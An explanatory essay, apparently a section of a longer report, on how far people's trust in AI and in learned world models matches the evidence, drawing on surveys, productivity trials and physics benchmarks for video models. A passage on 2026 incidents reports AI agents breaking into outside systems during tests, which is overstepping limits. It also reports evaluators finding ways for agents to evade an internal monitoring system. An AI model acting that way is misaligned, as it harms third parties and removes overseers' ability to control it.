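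So the developers may have been right about AI by the time of the second experiment, or their enthusiasm may have made the experiment unable to show that they were wrong. TFD (2026) re-analysed the same data in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* and estimated a 12% speedup on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially, compared with 6% overall. The developers could apparently tell to some extent where AI would help, even if they misjudged how much.

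Self-reports have since become much more optimistic. Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, whose median estimate was that AI made them three times as fast. Their median estimates of the increase in the value of their work were lower, between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on the wording of the question. The gap may arise because people use AI for low-value tasks that would have taken a long time by hand. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of value, perhaps because they knew about the first trial. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold increase in value on two or more questions. METR could view the work of two of them and was confident that both had overstated the gain.

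### Why use grew while stated trust stayed low

Surveys show that people's trust in AI has not risen with their use of it. The University of Melbourne, with the accounting firm KPMG, surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries between November 2024 and January 2025. Of these, 66% used AI with some regularity but only 46% were willing to trust it, according to the university's *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge*. In the 17 countries also surveyed before ChatGPT's release in 2022, people had become less trusting, IT-Online reports. The questions covered AI in general, so they are only a rough guide to trust in language models.

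The pattern is sharper among programmers. *Developers remain willing but reluctant to use AI* (2025) presents a survey of more than 49,000 developers by the question-and-answer site Stack Overflow. The Decoder's *Developers rely on AI tools more than ever, but trust is slipping* reports that 84% used AI tools or planned to in 2025, up from 76% a year earlier, but the share who trusted the tools' accuracy fell from 43% to 33%.

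Using a tool without trusting it isn't inconsistent if people can still gain from it. Suppose a model's draft saves a programmer 30 minutes when it is right, which happens 60% of the time, and she always spends five minutes checking it. She saves 13 minutes per task on average (0.6 × 30 − 5). She could truthfully say she doesn't trust the model and still use it for every task. If checking took 20 minutes, she would lose two minutes per task on average, so the time spent checking can matter as much as the model's accuracy.

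In *Verification Without Distrust*, Pyae (2026) found the same combination of heavy use and limited trust among 153 frequent chatbot users, most of them students. Only 37% agreed that they generally trusted a chatbot's answers, but 83% said chatbots helped them with their tasks. About two thirds said they double-checked information before acting on it, and those who trusted chatbots more were no less likely to say so. The correlation between trust and checking was 0.01 (95% confidence interval −0.15 to 0.17), which is consistent with a small effect but not a large one. For many of these users, checking seems to be a habit that doesn't depend on trust.

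People also use AI partly because they expect benefits. *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025) reports that half of Australians use AI regularly and 65% expect benefits such as spending less time on mundane tasks, although their trust in it is low.

It is harder to explain why programmers' trust fell in a year when the models improved. They may have started out too trusting and then seen more mistakes as they used AI more. They may have moved on to harder tasks, where models fail more often, or the people who took up AI later may have been more sceptical from the start. The surveys can't separate these explanations, because they don't follow the same people over time or record whether the AI was right.

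### The case that users adapt sensibly

The experiments may understate how well users judge when to trust a model. Kim et al. and Steyvers et al. chose questions that people couldn't easily answer, and most participants couldn't freely look things up. In ordinary life, people can search the web, run the code or ask a colleague, and they often ask models about things they partly know.

Users scrutinize AI answers quite a lot in records of real conversations. Biswas and Lin examined 368,644 replies to answers that contained something to check, and in 28.7% of them the user asked for evidence or confirmation, or disputed the answer. The true rate of checking may be higher, because the records don't show whether users clicked on a link or searched elsewhere. Pyae's participants also reported directing their effort sensibly. Asked what they always verified, 68% named factual content and 52% named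 numbers, but only 37% named creative ideas, which are rarely right or wrong. Waters (2026) concludes in *Stack Overflow Survey* that developers treat AI as a fast but fallible collaborator and keep responsibility for checking its work.

This is good evidence that many people don't simply believe whatever a model tells them, but weaker evidence that they catch its mistakes. Pyae relied on self-reports, which can be wrong even when sincere, as they were when METR's developers reported their own speed. Biswas and Lin counted a reply such as "Are you sure?" as checking, although that only asks the same system again. They also didn't measure whether the answers were right, so their data can't distinguish someone who disputes 29% of answers at random from someone who disputes only the wrong ones.

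People's general caution therefore seems reasonable, and it has probably grown with experience. There is much weaker evidence that they apply it to the answers that warrant it, especially when they lack the knowledge to judge an answer or an easy way to check it. Links to relevant evidence and honest statements of uncertainty seem more useful than further warnings that AI makes mistakes, which most users already believe.

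### What the incidents of 2026 changed

All of this research concerns answers that a person can accept or reject. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity test. Anthropic later disclosed four incidents in which Claude models had broken into real outside systems during tests. A user could have received many correct answers from these models without learning anything about the risk of such break-ins, because nobody had asked the models to carry them out.

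The incidents are a strong reason to doubt companies' assurances that their agents are safely contained, but a much weaker reason to doubt a model's answer to a history question. It is unclear whether the public has drawn this distinction. The trust surveys described above took place before the incidents became known, so they can't show whether trust changed afterward. In an AP-NORC poll published in October 2026, 64% of American adults said AI was developing too fast, but that question was about pace rather than trust, and a single poll can't show how much the incidents affected the answers.

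The effect on regulators is easier to see. In November, California sued OpenAI, alleging that the attack on Hugging Face was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. In December, Reuters cited a Bloomberg report that the European Commission planned formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic. Lawsuits and investigations can force companies to produce evidence that ordinary users cannot demand.

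Evaluators have begun to test AI companies' safeguards as well as their models. In October, METR reported that two researchers, one of its own and one from Redwood Research, had spent three weeks looking for gaps in OpenAI's system for monitoring its internal agents. They found several ways for an agent to avoid monitoring. They also learned that when their work began, OpenAI was not monitoring its reinforcement learning runs, in which models learn by trial and error. OpenAI says it now monitors all such runs for its most capable models.

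## What tests of learned world models have found

A monitoring system can catch an agent's mistake as it happens. A learned world model could reveal the mistake earlier by predicting an action's results before the agent takes it. Developers hope to train robots and driverless cars inside such predictions, where accidents do no physical harm. This works only if the predictions match the real world in the ways that matter for the task.

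Some learned world models turn each camera image into a compact list of numbers, called a latent state, and predict how the list will change after an action. According to the survey *World Models*, agents in the Dreamer series learn complex behaviour entirely by practising on predicted states. Meta's V-JEPA 2 also predicts internal representations of hidden or future parts of a video, so it doesn't have to predict details such as every leaf on a tree.

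Other models predict video frames, including OpenAI's Sora, Nvidia's Cosmos, and any video generator that continues a scene from a starting picture. Most of these models start from random noise and remove it step by step until a video appears. Some models produce scenes that a person or robot can explore. Google DeepMind's Genie generates environments that respond to a user's actions, and some driving systems predict which parts of the three-dimensional space around a car other objects will fill.

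Anyone can notice when a predicted video looks wrong, but to check a latent state, researchers have to compare it with later observations or work out what its numbers represent.

### What a convincing video shows

Video generators learn to produce frames that resemble real footage. A convincing video is good evidence that a model has learned how such scenes usually look and move, but much weaker evidence that the events obey physical laws or would follow from the particular starting picture.

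Wu, Cui and colleagues (2026) note in *WorldReasonBench* that a video meant to show an apple dropping from a branch may have smooth motion and attractive lighting even if the apple accelerates upwards. They gave 11 generators 436 starting pictures with instructions, then used AI models to answer questions about the videos and grade the answers. The best generator, Seedance 2.0, scored 39.8 out of 100. For Sora 2's videos, 35% of the answers were correct when the instruction stated only a general aim, and 45% when it also described the change that should happen.

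In *World Models' Last Exam in Physics*, Gao, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured the generated videos so that they could rely less on an AI judge. For example, a ball thrown at 45 degrees with speed v, under gravity of strength g and with negligible air resistance, should rise to a height of v²/4g and land v²/g away. The height should therefore be a quarter of the distance, whatever the values of v and g. A program can track the ball in the video, measure both lengths in pixels and check the ratio without knowing the scale of the scene.

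The benchmark has 40 such tasks, including pendulums, melting ice and magnets. The best of eight generators scored 57.76 out of 100. Fifteen percent of the score depends on whether objects persist and the video stays coherent, so the result doesn't mean that the generator obeyed the laws 58% of the time. An AI model judges persistence and coherence, and a video it rates too low gets no credit for physics. The measurements also cover only what a camera can see.

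A video generator could show the same convincing fall for a box that should fall and for one that should stay put. Even a perfect measurement of one video would not reveal this more basic failure, and a viewer who saw only that video might not notice anything wrong.

### The Flip Test

In *The Flip Test*, Luo, Yu and colleagues (2026) gave 11 video models 300 pairs of pictures that look almost the same but lead to different outcomes. Half of the pairs were computer simulations and half were realistic scenes. In one pair, a 20-centimetre cube rests near the edge of a desk. The cube stays if its centre of mass is 2.9 centimetres inside the edge and falls if its centre of mass is 2.9 centimetres past the edge. In other pairs, a ball is slightly wider or slightly narrower than a pipe, or a seesaw tips one way or the other.

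For each picture, the model received a short text that listed the possible outcomes without identifying the right one, and generated a video. It solved a pair only if both videos showed the right outcome. A model that guessed at random between two outcomes would get each picture right half the time, so it would solve 25% of the pairs (1/2 × 1/2). A model that always gave the same answer would get exactly one picture right in every pair, so it would solve 0%.

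The best model, Google's Gemini Omni Flash 1.1, solved 18.3% on average. The others solved between 5.7% and 14.3%, and no model solved more than 5.3% of the simulated pairs. Larger and newer models did little better. The table shows the best model's results.

| What the two videos showed | Simulated pairs | Realistic pairs |
|---|---|---|
| The right outcome in both | 8 | 47 |
| The same outcome in both | 100 | 86 |
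| Different outcomes, but the wrong ones | 4 | 4 |
| An unclear outcome, or one the judges disagreed about | 38 | 13 |

Random guessing would score 25%, and scores below that mostly reflect how often the models gave the same answer to both halves of a pair. Unclear videos also count as wrong. A model that guessed, but produced as many unclear or disputed pairs as Gemini Omni Flash, would have solved about 21%.

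The models were somewhat sensitive to the pictures. The 11 models showed clearly different outcomes for a realistic pair in 362 cases, and matched the outcomes to the correct pictures in 307 of them. For simulated pairs, they did so in 60 of 102 cases, hardly better than chance. Luo and colleagues suggest that realistic pictures contain familiar clues, such as a ring that is clearly wider than the post it must land on. The simulated pairs keep appearances the same and change only the quantity that decides the outcome.

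A model could also pass by reacting to every small change in a picture. To test for this, Luo and colleagues used sets of four pictures separated by equal steps. For example, a uniform box might have 38%, 46%, 54% and 62% of its length past the edge. Only the step from 46% to 54% crosses the tipping point, so only that step should change the prediction. But the video models changed their predictions about as often on the other steps. The two rates differed by at most seven percentage points for any model, and every difference could have been due to chance.

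Another experiment included cases that were not so close. The researchers moved objects through 30 positions, from clearly on one side of the boundary to clearly on the other. Each of the three video models they tested kept roughly the same preference for one outcome throughout, even at the ends of the range, where the right answer was easiest to see.

### Where the failure lies

To predict what the box will do, a system has to read its position from the picture and work out what follows. A video model must also draw the result. Luo and colleagues tested the drawing separately by stating the right outcome in the prompt, for example that the box tips over and falls. The best score rose from 18.3% to 73.7%. Video models can therefore usually draw the right future when the prompt describes it, though the best model still failed on more than a quarter of the pairs.

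The researchers also gave the pictures to systems that didn't have to draw anything, including Gemini 4 Argon, a vision-language model, which takes in pictures and answers in text. It solved 87.3% of the realistic pairs, compared with 31.3% for the best video model, but it was right only 38% of the time on the pictures nearest the boundary.

The same model did better as a coding agent that could write programs to measure the picture before answering. It solved 93.3% of the realistic pairs and got over 99% of the 30-position pictures right. In a further version, the agent also built a physics simulation from its measurements, but running it changed only four of 761 predictions. The physics was therefore easy for this agent once it had measured the scene.

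These comparisons show that the starting picture contains enough information to predict the outcome. They are weaker evidence about what goes wrong inside a video model, because the vision-language model and the agent are different systems. A video model might represent the box's position incorrectly, or it might represent it correctly but fail to use it, perhaps because falling boxes are more common in its training videos.

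The scores also depend on AI judges. Two other Gemini models classified what each video showed, without seeing the right answer. They agreed on about 86% of the videos, and one of them matched a human's label on 79% of a sample of 600. Judging errors could lower only the video models' scores, since the other systems answered in text. But these errors can't explain most of the gap, because when the prompt gave the outcome, one of the same judges marked the best video model correct on 86.7% of the realistic pairs.

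Most of the researchers work at Google DeepMind, and Google also makes the judges, the best video model and the systems that beat it, so it would be valuable for outsiders to repeat the test. Most of the realistic pictures were edited or synthetic, and only 59 of the 300 came from filmed events. The test also mainly covers rigid objects whose behavior depends on a single quantity, so it can't show how well the models predict scenes with several interacting causes.

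### A lamp in an earthquake

Video models can learn some physical laws from video alone. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Physical Laws without Physics Loss?*, trained six existing video generators on 5,206 simulated videos of a lamp hanging from a ceiling during an earthquake. They trained the generators only to match the videos and gave them no equation of motion. Three of the generators, Wan2.2, HunyuanVideo-1.5 and Cosmos3-Nano, had done badly on the Flip Test.

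The researchers then tested whether the lamps in new videos moved as real lamps would.

| What a real lamp does | Generators that reproduced it |
|---|---|
| Swings most when the shaking matches its natural rhythm | All six |
| Rises along an arc at both ends of its swing, because the rod is rigid | Five |
| Takes longer over a wide swing than a narrow one | Five after watching two seconds of motion, one from a single picture |

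The last effect is subtle. A swing that reaches an angle θ (in radians) on each side takes roughly T₀(1 + θ²/16), where T₀ is the time a very small swing takes. The extra time is about 0.2% at 10 degrees and about 7% at 60 degrees. In the training videos, the effect accounted for less than 1% of the lamp's movement (measured by squared distance), so a generator could have matched the videos almost perfectly without learning the effect.

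A generator could also have copied the timing from the two seconds of motion it saw. Li and colleagues tested this by showing it a false swing that ended in the same position but had a timing that didn't depend on the width. The generators that had learned the effect still reproduced most of it.

The video generators did much worse when given a single picture than when given a short video. When HunyuanVideo started from a picture of a lamp at 60 degrees, the lamp hung motionless in mid-air. When it started from two seconds of video ending in the same position, the lamp swung almost as a real one would. The generator had learned the law governing the swing but couldn't infer from a still picture how the lamp was moving, or in this case that it was about to start. Li and colleagues conclude that a generator may produce a wrong video because it misjudges the starting state, not because it hasn't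 learned the law.

This offers a more hopeful explanation of the Flip Test, where the models also had only one picture, but it does not show that the models in that test already knew the relevant physics. Before the extra training, none of the six generators produced a normal swing in any of 60 cases. The training videos also had a fixed camera and a black background, which make motion unusually easy to follow. The experiment shows what video generators can learn from suitable examples, but gives little evidence of what they have learned from ordinary footage.

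What the models learned carried over to some new cases. *FoLaSim* (Gu and Yan, 2026) cites earlier work in which video models imitated similar training examples, matching them by colour before size, speed or shape. Wan2.2 did more than imitate. When the lamps were longer or shorter than any in its training, it gave them a natural rhythm that matched their true length to within about 6%, although the nearest training lengths were 14 to 17% away. It took the length from the picture even when the researchers supplied a false number.

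The researchers also trained two models that had never seen other videos. On cases like those in training, these models had about half the error of Wan2.2, and after two seconds of motion they reproduced the slower wide swings too. But when a scene contained three lamps, the models merged them into one. As in the orbit experiments, the lowest error on familiar cases was a poor guide to which model to use in a new setting.

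Brief events were harder to learn. Li and colleagues trained a version of Wan2.2 on a block that rocks during an earthquake and loses speed each time it hits the floor. In the generated videos, the block lost at most 31% of the speed it should have lost. This error is serious for anyone who wants to use such a model for robots, which have to predict what happens when they touch things.

### Physical quantities inside video models

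Researchers have also looked for physics in models' internal activity. Joseph, Garrido and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Physics in Video World Models*, trained probes on every layer of V-JEPA 2 and a similar model, VideoMAE-v2. In these experiments, both models turn video into internal representations that other programs can use, rather than generating video.

In the early layers of V-JEPA 2, a probe could hardly distinguish physically possible videos from impossible ones, such as those where an object vanishes. About a third of the way through the network, the probe's accuracy rose sharply to between 85% and 95%. Probes could read an object's speed from the earliest layers, but they could read its direction only from about a third of the way through.

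Joseph and colleagues found almost no overlap between the patterns of activity that encoded an object's direction and those that separated possible from impossible events. A model that worked like a video game's physics engine would instead store direction once and use it for many purposes, including judging whether an event is possible. Direction was also spread over dozens of patterns. When the researchers altered a single pattern, the direction they read out was still more than 80 degrees from their target, but altering all the patterns together brought it within half a degree. Their evidence that they had changed the direction came from probes, since there was no generated video to check. They concluded that the model represents physics in a scattered way that depends on the task.

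In *Does Physics Live in the Activations?*, Kneifl, Skalski and colleagues (2026) studied three video generators and found that probes could read speed, momentum and the strength of gravity from the generators' activity. They also tested whether the generators used one quantity, the direction of a rolling ball. They took cases where the ball would roll left and pushed the activity towards the pattern for "right". In all three generators, this reversed the ball in the video more often than asking for a rightward roll in the prompt, which worked at most 30% of the time. Pushing towards "left" never reversed it.

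So at least some of this information affects what the generators draw. But the probes show only that a generator represents quantities such as speed, not that it applies the laws connecting them. One of the three generators, CogVideoX-1.5, had the lowest score on the Flip Test, partly because many of its videos were unclear. That score is compatible with the probe results because Kneifl and colleagues recorded the model's activity while it was removing noise from a finished video. It is easier to recognise the effect of gravity in a fall that is already partly visible than to decide from one picture whether anything will fall.

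Another way to test whether a model has learned physics is to treat its prediction error as a measure of surprise. *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos* (2025) reports that V-JEPA, the predecessor of V-JEPA 2, accurately distinguished videos that obey physical laws from videos that break them. Psychologists test babies similarly, by measuring whether they look longer at impossible events.

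Hristov, Slavov and Vasilev (2026), in *When Does Latent Prediction Error Support Physical Surprise Claims*, show how such a test can mislead. They made videos of a ball dropping towards either a solid platform or a gap. In each setting, the ball either stopped at platform height or kept falling.

| Setting | Ball stops | Ball keeps falling |
|---|---|---|
| Solid platform | Possible | Impossible |
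| Gap | Impossible | Possible |

V-JEPA 2's average error was higher when the ball stopped, in both settings. Over the gap, where stopping was impossible, the higher error looked like surprise. Over the platform, however, the model predicted an ordinary landing less accurately than a ball passing through a solid object. When the researchers used a single error threshold to identify impossible events, they were right 81% of the time over the gap but only 27% over the platform. Anyone who had tested only the gap could easily have concluded that the model understood solid objects.

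### Good control with poor predictions

Failures are easier to miss in models that predict latent states, because people usually judge these models by how well an agent performs with them. *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models* (Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider, 2026) tests the predictions directly. A model encodes what it has observed so far, then predicts, say, ten steps ahead from the agent's actions alone. The researchers compare this prediction with the model's encoding of what it actually observes after those ten steps. A perfect match scores 100%.

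Researchers tested three systems, DreamerV3, TD-MPC2 and LeWM, on simple simulated tasks. In one task, an agent has to swing up a pole attached to a moving cart. TD-MPC2's predictions ten steps ahead scored 97.4% when it received the exact positions and speeds, but only 29.6% when it had to learn from images. Across the tasks, agents could still earn high rewards with predictions this poor.

This is possible because TD-MPC2 also learns directly which actions tend to earn rewards, and that knowledge can make up for bad predictions. When the researchers planned with the predictions alone, the versions trained on images did far worse at swinging up the pole and at a similar pendulum task.

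Part of the difficulty was estimating speed, which a single image doesn't show. The systems received several frames or kept a memory of earlier ones, but they still estimated speeds less accurately than positions. When the researchers supplied the true speeds at the start, TD-MPC2's score rose from 29.6% to 80.8%. Similarly, most generators in the lamp experiment could continue a motion correctly only after they were shown some of it.

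LeWM, which learns to predict without being rewarded for any task, had the opposite problem. When given images, it scored 96.7% on predictions ten steps ahead but earned only 151 points for swinging up the pole, compared with 757 when it received exact positions and speeds. The swing takes much longer than ten steps, so accurate predictions over a fraction of a second weren't enough to plan it.

Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider present these results as counterexamples and don't claim that all latent world models fail in this way. Their tasks were simple and had no randomness, and larger systems may behave differently. But the counterexamples are enough to show that an agent's success doesn't prove its world model is accurate. A company that wants to use a robot's world model to plan a new job therefore has to test the model's predictions directly, over at least as long a period as the job takes.

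## Whether trust in world models will repeat the pattern

Developers can check a learned world model's predictions more directly than most answers from a language model. If the model predicts where a cube will be in half a second, a camera can record where it actually is at that time. A robot that works all day collects thousands of these comparisons with almost no extra work. This is the best reason to expect that trust in world models will match the evidence more closely than trust in language models has.

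Engineers can also use a world model to predict what would have followed from a different action. Yann LeCun, who left his job as Meta's chief AI scientist in 2025 to found AMI Labs, treats this as the defining feature. He sees a world model as something that lets an agent "predict the consequences of its own actions", according to *All the world's a robot-staging ground for tech entrepreneurs building 'physical AI'* (O'Brien, 2026). A language model can answer questions about alternatives too, but its written explanation may not match the process that produced its choice. When a robot plans with a world model, the predictions are part of how it chooses its actions.

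### Planning towards an explicit goal

In VentureBeat's *Three ways AI is learning to understand the physical world*, LeCun argues that planning also makes these systems easier to control, because people choose the goals and the systems are built so that they can do nothing except accomplish them.

Suppose a robot has to carry a drink to a table. Its engineers write a cost function that adds the drink's final distance from the table to a large penalty for spilling. A planning program proposes many sequences of actions, the world model predicts the result of each, and the robot carries out the sequence with the lowest predicted cost. If the engineers also want the robot to be fast, they can add a term for speed without retraining the world model. Nobody can edit a language model's aims this easily, because they aren't written explicitly in its weights.

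This is a real advantage, but it depends on the cost function expressing what people want and on the predictions being right. *Towards Safe World Models*, a survey by Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), warns that a search for the best plan can favour actions whose outcomes the model predicts too optimistically. Suppose 999 out of 1,000 plans would spill the drink. The model correctly predicts that the one good plan is safe, but wrongly predicts the same for 1% of the bad ones. About 11 plans then look safe, and all but one of them would spill the drink. The model is right about 99% of the plans, yet the robot will probably choose a bad one. LeCun's guarantee therefore applies to the predicted cost, which may differ from the real one.

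### Measuring whether a model responds to actions

A planner compares actions, so a world model has to predict how their results differ. Gaggar, Berry and Murphey (2026), in *Does Your World Model Know Actions Have Consequences?*, propose a way to measure this. They run a simulated robot twice from exactly the same starting point and change its first action slightly in the second run. The difference between the two outcomes is the true change, Δ. The difference between the model's two predictions is the predicted change, Δ̂. Their score is

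AP = ‖Δ̂ − Δ‖ / ‖Δ‖

where the double bars mean the size of a change that may involve several numbers, such as a position in three dimensions. A perfect model scores 0. A model that ignores the changed action scores 1, and a model can score above 1 by predicting a change in the wrong direction or one that is much too large.

For example, suppose a gentle push slides a cube 10 cm and a firmer push slides it 12 cm, so the true change is 2 cm.

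| Model | Prediction for the gentle push | Prediction for the firmer push | Error each time | Predicted change | AP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 11 cm | 13 cm | 1 cm | 2 cm | 0 |
| B | 11 cm | 11 cm | 1 cm | 0 cm | 1 |
| C | 9 cm | 13 cm | 1 cm | 4 cm | 1 |

An ordinary accuracy test can't distinguish these models, because each is off by 1 cm every time. But model B would give a planner no basis for choosing between the two pushes, and model C would predict twice the actual difference between them. Model A's constant error disappears when one prediction is subtracted from the other, so the model is good enough for deciding which push sends the cube further, but not for stopping the cube 1 cm from the edge of a table.

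Gaggar and colleagues tried the measure on TD-MPC2, one of the systems that earned high rewards despite poor predictions. They retrained only the part that predicts the next state, using 100,000 interactions each time. One version learned from successful demonstrations, and another from demonstrations with random variation added to the actions. The table shows their results for inserting a peg into the side of a box.

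| Steps ahead | State error, demonstrations only | State error, varied actions | AP, demonstrations only | AP, varied actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.89 | 0.65 |
| 5 | 0.154 | 0.120 | 1.39 | 0.75 |
| 10 | 0.342 | 0.254 | 2.23 | 1.43 |

One step ahead, the two versions predicted the state equally well, but the version trained only on demonstrations was much worse at predicting the effect of a changed action. The demonstrations showed an expert succeeding and included few examples of what happens when the robot's hand moves the wrong way. Ten steps ahead, both versions did worse than a model that ignored the change.

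The results were less tidy when the robot had to push a cube. One step ahead, the version trained only on demonstrations scored 0.76 and the other 1.31. Some of the score comes from the probe that converts the model's latent state into positions, which would have scored 0.58 on this test and 0.30 on the peg even with a perfect latent state. Gaggar and colleagues have not yet shown that a better score leads to better plans.

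A bigger limitation is that the measure works only in simulation, because it requires restarting from exactly the same state. On a real table, small differences in where someone puts the cube back could affect the result as much as the changed push. Researchers might get around this by repeating each push many times and comparing averages, as in a drug trial, but that would take far more work.

### Recovering a world model from an agent's choices

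Engineers may be able to obtain a world model even from an agent they didn't design to have one. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that any agent able to achieve a wide enough range of long-term goals must contain enough information to predict its environment. The paper also shows how to extract this information by watching the agent's choices, without looking inside it.

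Suppose an experimenter wants to know how often a sticking door opens for a robot. The robot must press a left or a right button and then try the door 100 times. If it pressed left, it succeeds when the door opens at most k times, and if it pressed right, it succeeds when the door opens more than k times. A competent robot presses the button that gives it the better chance. The experimenter repeats the task with larger values of k, and if the robot switches from right to left when k reaches 70, the door opens about 70% of the time. Similar tests for every state and action produce a full table of probabilities, which is a world model.

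The theorem rests on several assumptions:

- The environment has a finite number of states, and the agent can observe them fully and get from any one to any other.
- The environment's rules stay the same, and at least two actions are available.
- The agent does not choose at random.
- For every goal with up to n steps, the agent's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance.

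If the true probability of some result is P, the recovered estimate is off by at most √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))). With δ = 0.1 and n = 101, the error is at most about 7.5 percentage points for an event with a 50% probability. For an event with a 1% probability, it is at most 1.5 points, so the estimate could be anywhere from 0 to 2.5%. Rare events are often the ones that matter most in safety work, but Richens and colleagues point out that an agent can meet the conditions without having learned about some of them.

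They also prove that the result doesn't extend to agents that pursue only immediate goals. Even if such an agent is perfect at reaching the right next state, nobody can recover any of the probabilities from its choices. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that act partly at random and to environments they can observe only in part. The taxi networks' incoherent maps don't contradict the theorem, because those networks could pursue only one kind of goal.

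Richens and colleagues hope that people could use recovered models to check an agent's plans, especially since the guarantee gets stronger as the agent becomes more capable. In a small experiment with 20 states and five actions, they recovered accurate models on average, even from agents that failed completely at some goals. But a busy street has too many states for anyone to list. An auditor would also first have to establish that the agent is competent at long-term goals, which is often what the audit is meant to find out. And the theorem doesn't show that the agent uses its world model to plan. The theorem is a good reason to think that capable agents have to learn how their environments work, but it isn't yet a practical way to audit a robot.

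### Why people may make the same mistakes

Realistic video could persuade people the way fluent text does. *National Security and Policy Implications of World Models* (Tran, 2026) cites a study of video generators that found essentially no correlation between visual realism and physical understanding. If that holds more widely, viewers can learn almost nothing about a model's grasp of physics from how real its videos look. The Flip Test's video models failed in this way, often showing the same plausible outcome for two pictures that should have led to different ones. Tran's evidence doesn't cover how viewers respond, so it doesn't show that people over-rely on simulated video as much as they do on written answers. Engineers who measure a model's predictions are probably at less risk of being misled than investors or officials who watch a demonstration.

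Models that predict latent states, such as the ones LeCun favours, can't mislead anyone by looking real. But Tran argues that when one fails, there is no output to examine, only the consequences. Such a model learns to discard details that don't help with its training task, and nobody can easily find out which ones it has discarded. Tran overstates the problem slightly, since researchers can use probes to read some physical quantities from V-JEPA 2's activity. Still, a company can't show a safety inspector such a model's prediction the way it could show a video.

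Errors also build up when a model uses its own predictions as input. In the peg task, the state error of the version trained only on demonstrations was about 14 times as large after ten steps as after one. *Latent World Models for Automated Driving* (Zeng and Dong, 2026) describes similar drift in driving models and adds that sharper images, or more accurate predictions of recorded drives, don't necessarily lead to safer driving. A recording shows only what happened after the driver's actual decision. If the car brakes earlier than it did in the recording, the driver behind may react differently, and the recording doesn't show what would happen then.

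Developers have disclosed little about their plans. In September 2026, the French site Begeek reported that a co-founder of AMI Labs would not discuss what the company was preparing. The head of a firm that supplies data to world model companies said he didn't know exactly what they used it for. Start-ups have ordinary commercial reasons for secrecy, so it is weak evidence about the quality of their models. Missing test results are more worrying. When Waymo announced its new driving simulator in February 2026, it gave no benchmark comparisons or independent validation data, according to the trade site Martechvibe.

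### World models that test other systems

Misplaced trust could do the most harm when a company uses one opaque system to decide whether another is safe. This approach is attractive because engineers can't have children run in front of a car thousands of times, but they can simulate as many such scenes as they want.

Waymo (2026) built its simulator on Google DeepMind's Genie 3. The simulator produces camera images and readings from lidar, which measures distance with lasers. Waymo says engineers can explore situations its cars have never encountered because Genie 3 learned from a very wide range of videos. Wayve, a British company that makes driving software, describes a similar simulator in *GAIA-2* (2025). Its successor, GAIA-3, lets engineers create dangerous variations of a scene. According to Autonomous Vehicle International, early studies show that test results in GAIA-3 closely match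 those from real driving. That claim is of little use to outsiders without a figure for how often the two agree.

It also matters how a company measures agreement between simulation and reality. Waabi, another developer of self-driving vehicles, argues that the most direct test is to drive the same scenarios in both. Matching overall statistics isn't enough. Suppose a vehicle brakes hard in 10 of 100 real scenarios and in 10 of the 100 simulated versions. The rates agree, but if the simulated ten are all different scenarios from the real ten, the simulator has predicted none of the real cases. Waabi sells its own simulation technology, but its argument is sound.

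Waymo could run such a test using the freeway construction closures its cars drove into. Engineers could recreate those closures in the simulator and run the software version that made the mistake. If the simulated cars also drove in, this would be some evidence that the simulator represents closures well enough to test a repair. If they stopped, seeing the repaired software stop in later simulations would be almost no evidence that the problem was fixed.

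### Google DeepMind's robot tests

*Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (Choromanski, Devin and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed public comparison of simulated and real results. It tests policies, the programs that choose a robot's actions, in a version of the video generator Veo 2 with further training on robot data. The simulator starts from pictures from the robot's four cameras. The policy chooses its next movements, the simulator generates video of the likely result, and the policy uses that video to choose again. After eight seconds, a person watches the result and decides whether the robot completed the task.

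The team compared these results with more than 1,600 real trials of a two-armed robot. In familiar scenes, the simulator ranked eight versions of the policy accurately, and predicted success rates rose and fell with the real ones. But it consistently underestimated how often the robot would succeed.

They then changed the scenes by adding a coloured cloth, a small or large soft toy, or an unfamiliar object for the robot to handle. The simulator correctly predicted that the unfamiliar object would lower the best policy's success rate the most, the cloth less, and the toys the least. The correlation between predicted and real success rates was 0.86, but it rests on only four pairs of numbers, one for each kind of change, and unrelated numbers would produce a correlation at least this high roughly 7% of the time. The team also compared five versions of the policy within each kind of change and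 again found strong correlations, except with unfamiliar objects, where every version did badly.

A high correlation doesn't show that the predicted rates are right. If three policies really succeed 80%, 60% and 40% of the time, and a simulator predicts 40%, 30% and 20%, the correlation is a perfect 1. A developer could safely use this simulator to choose the best policy, but a factory that needs a robot to succeed at least 75% of the time would wrongly reject that policy. A simulator that doubled the success rates of weak policies would rank them just as well, but it would be much more dangerous because the factory could accept a robot that fails too often.

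The simulator was most impressive at finding hazards. When told to grab a red block quickly, the simulated robot touched a person's hand. When told to close a laptop, it shut the lid on a pair of scissors. The team recreated both scenes with real props, and the real robot made the same mistakes.

This success doesn't require much trust in the simulator, because engineers can check any failure it shows with a careful physical test, much as Lean's kernel can check a proof from an unreliable source. Even a mediocre world model is therefore useful for finding possible failures. But if the robot never touches anyone's hand in a million simulated trials, the policy may be safe, or the simulator may be bad at showing hands. Engineers then have no suspicious scene to test physically, so they can trust the result only as far as they have evidence that the simulator is accurate.

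Choromanski and colleagues acknowledge that their world model has trouble with contact between objects, especially small ones. In one published example, an object appears from nowhere while the robot is handling something else. They also consider realistic simulations of a minute or more an unsolved problem. Many household tasks take much longer than eight seconds and involve constant contact.

### Who tests the tester

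If a company trusts a robot because it passed tests in a simulator, someone has to show that the simulator predicts reality. If the company uses another AI model to judge the simulated videos, someone has to test that model too. This resembles the regress that Durán found in programs that explain other programs, and it can end the same way, with an observation. Google DeepMind supported its simulator with observations from real trials.

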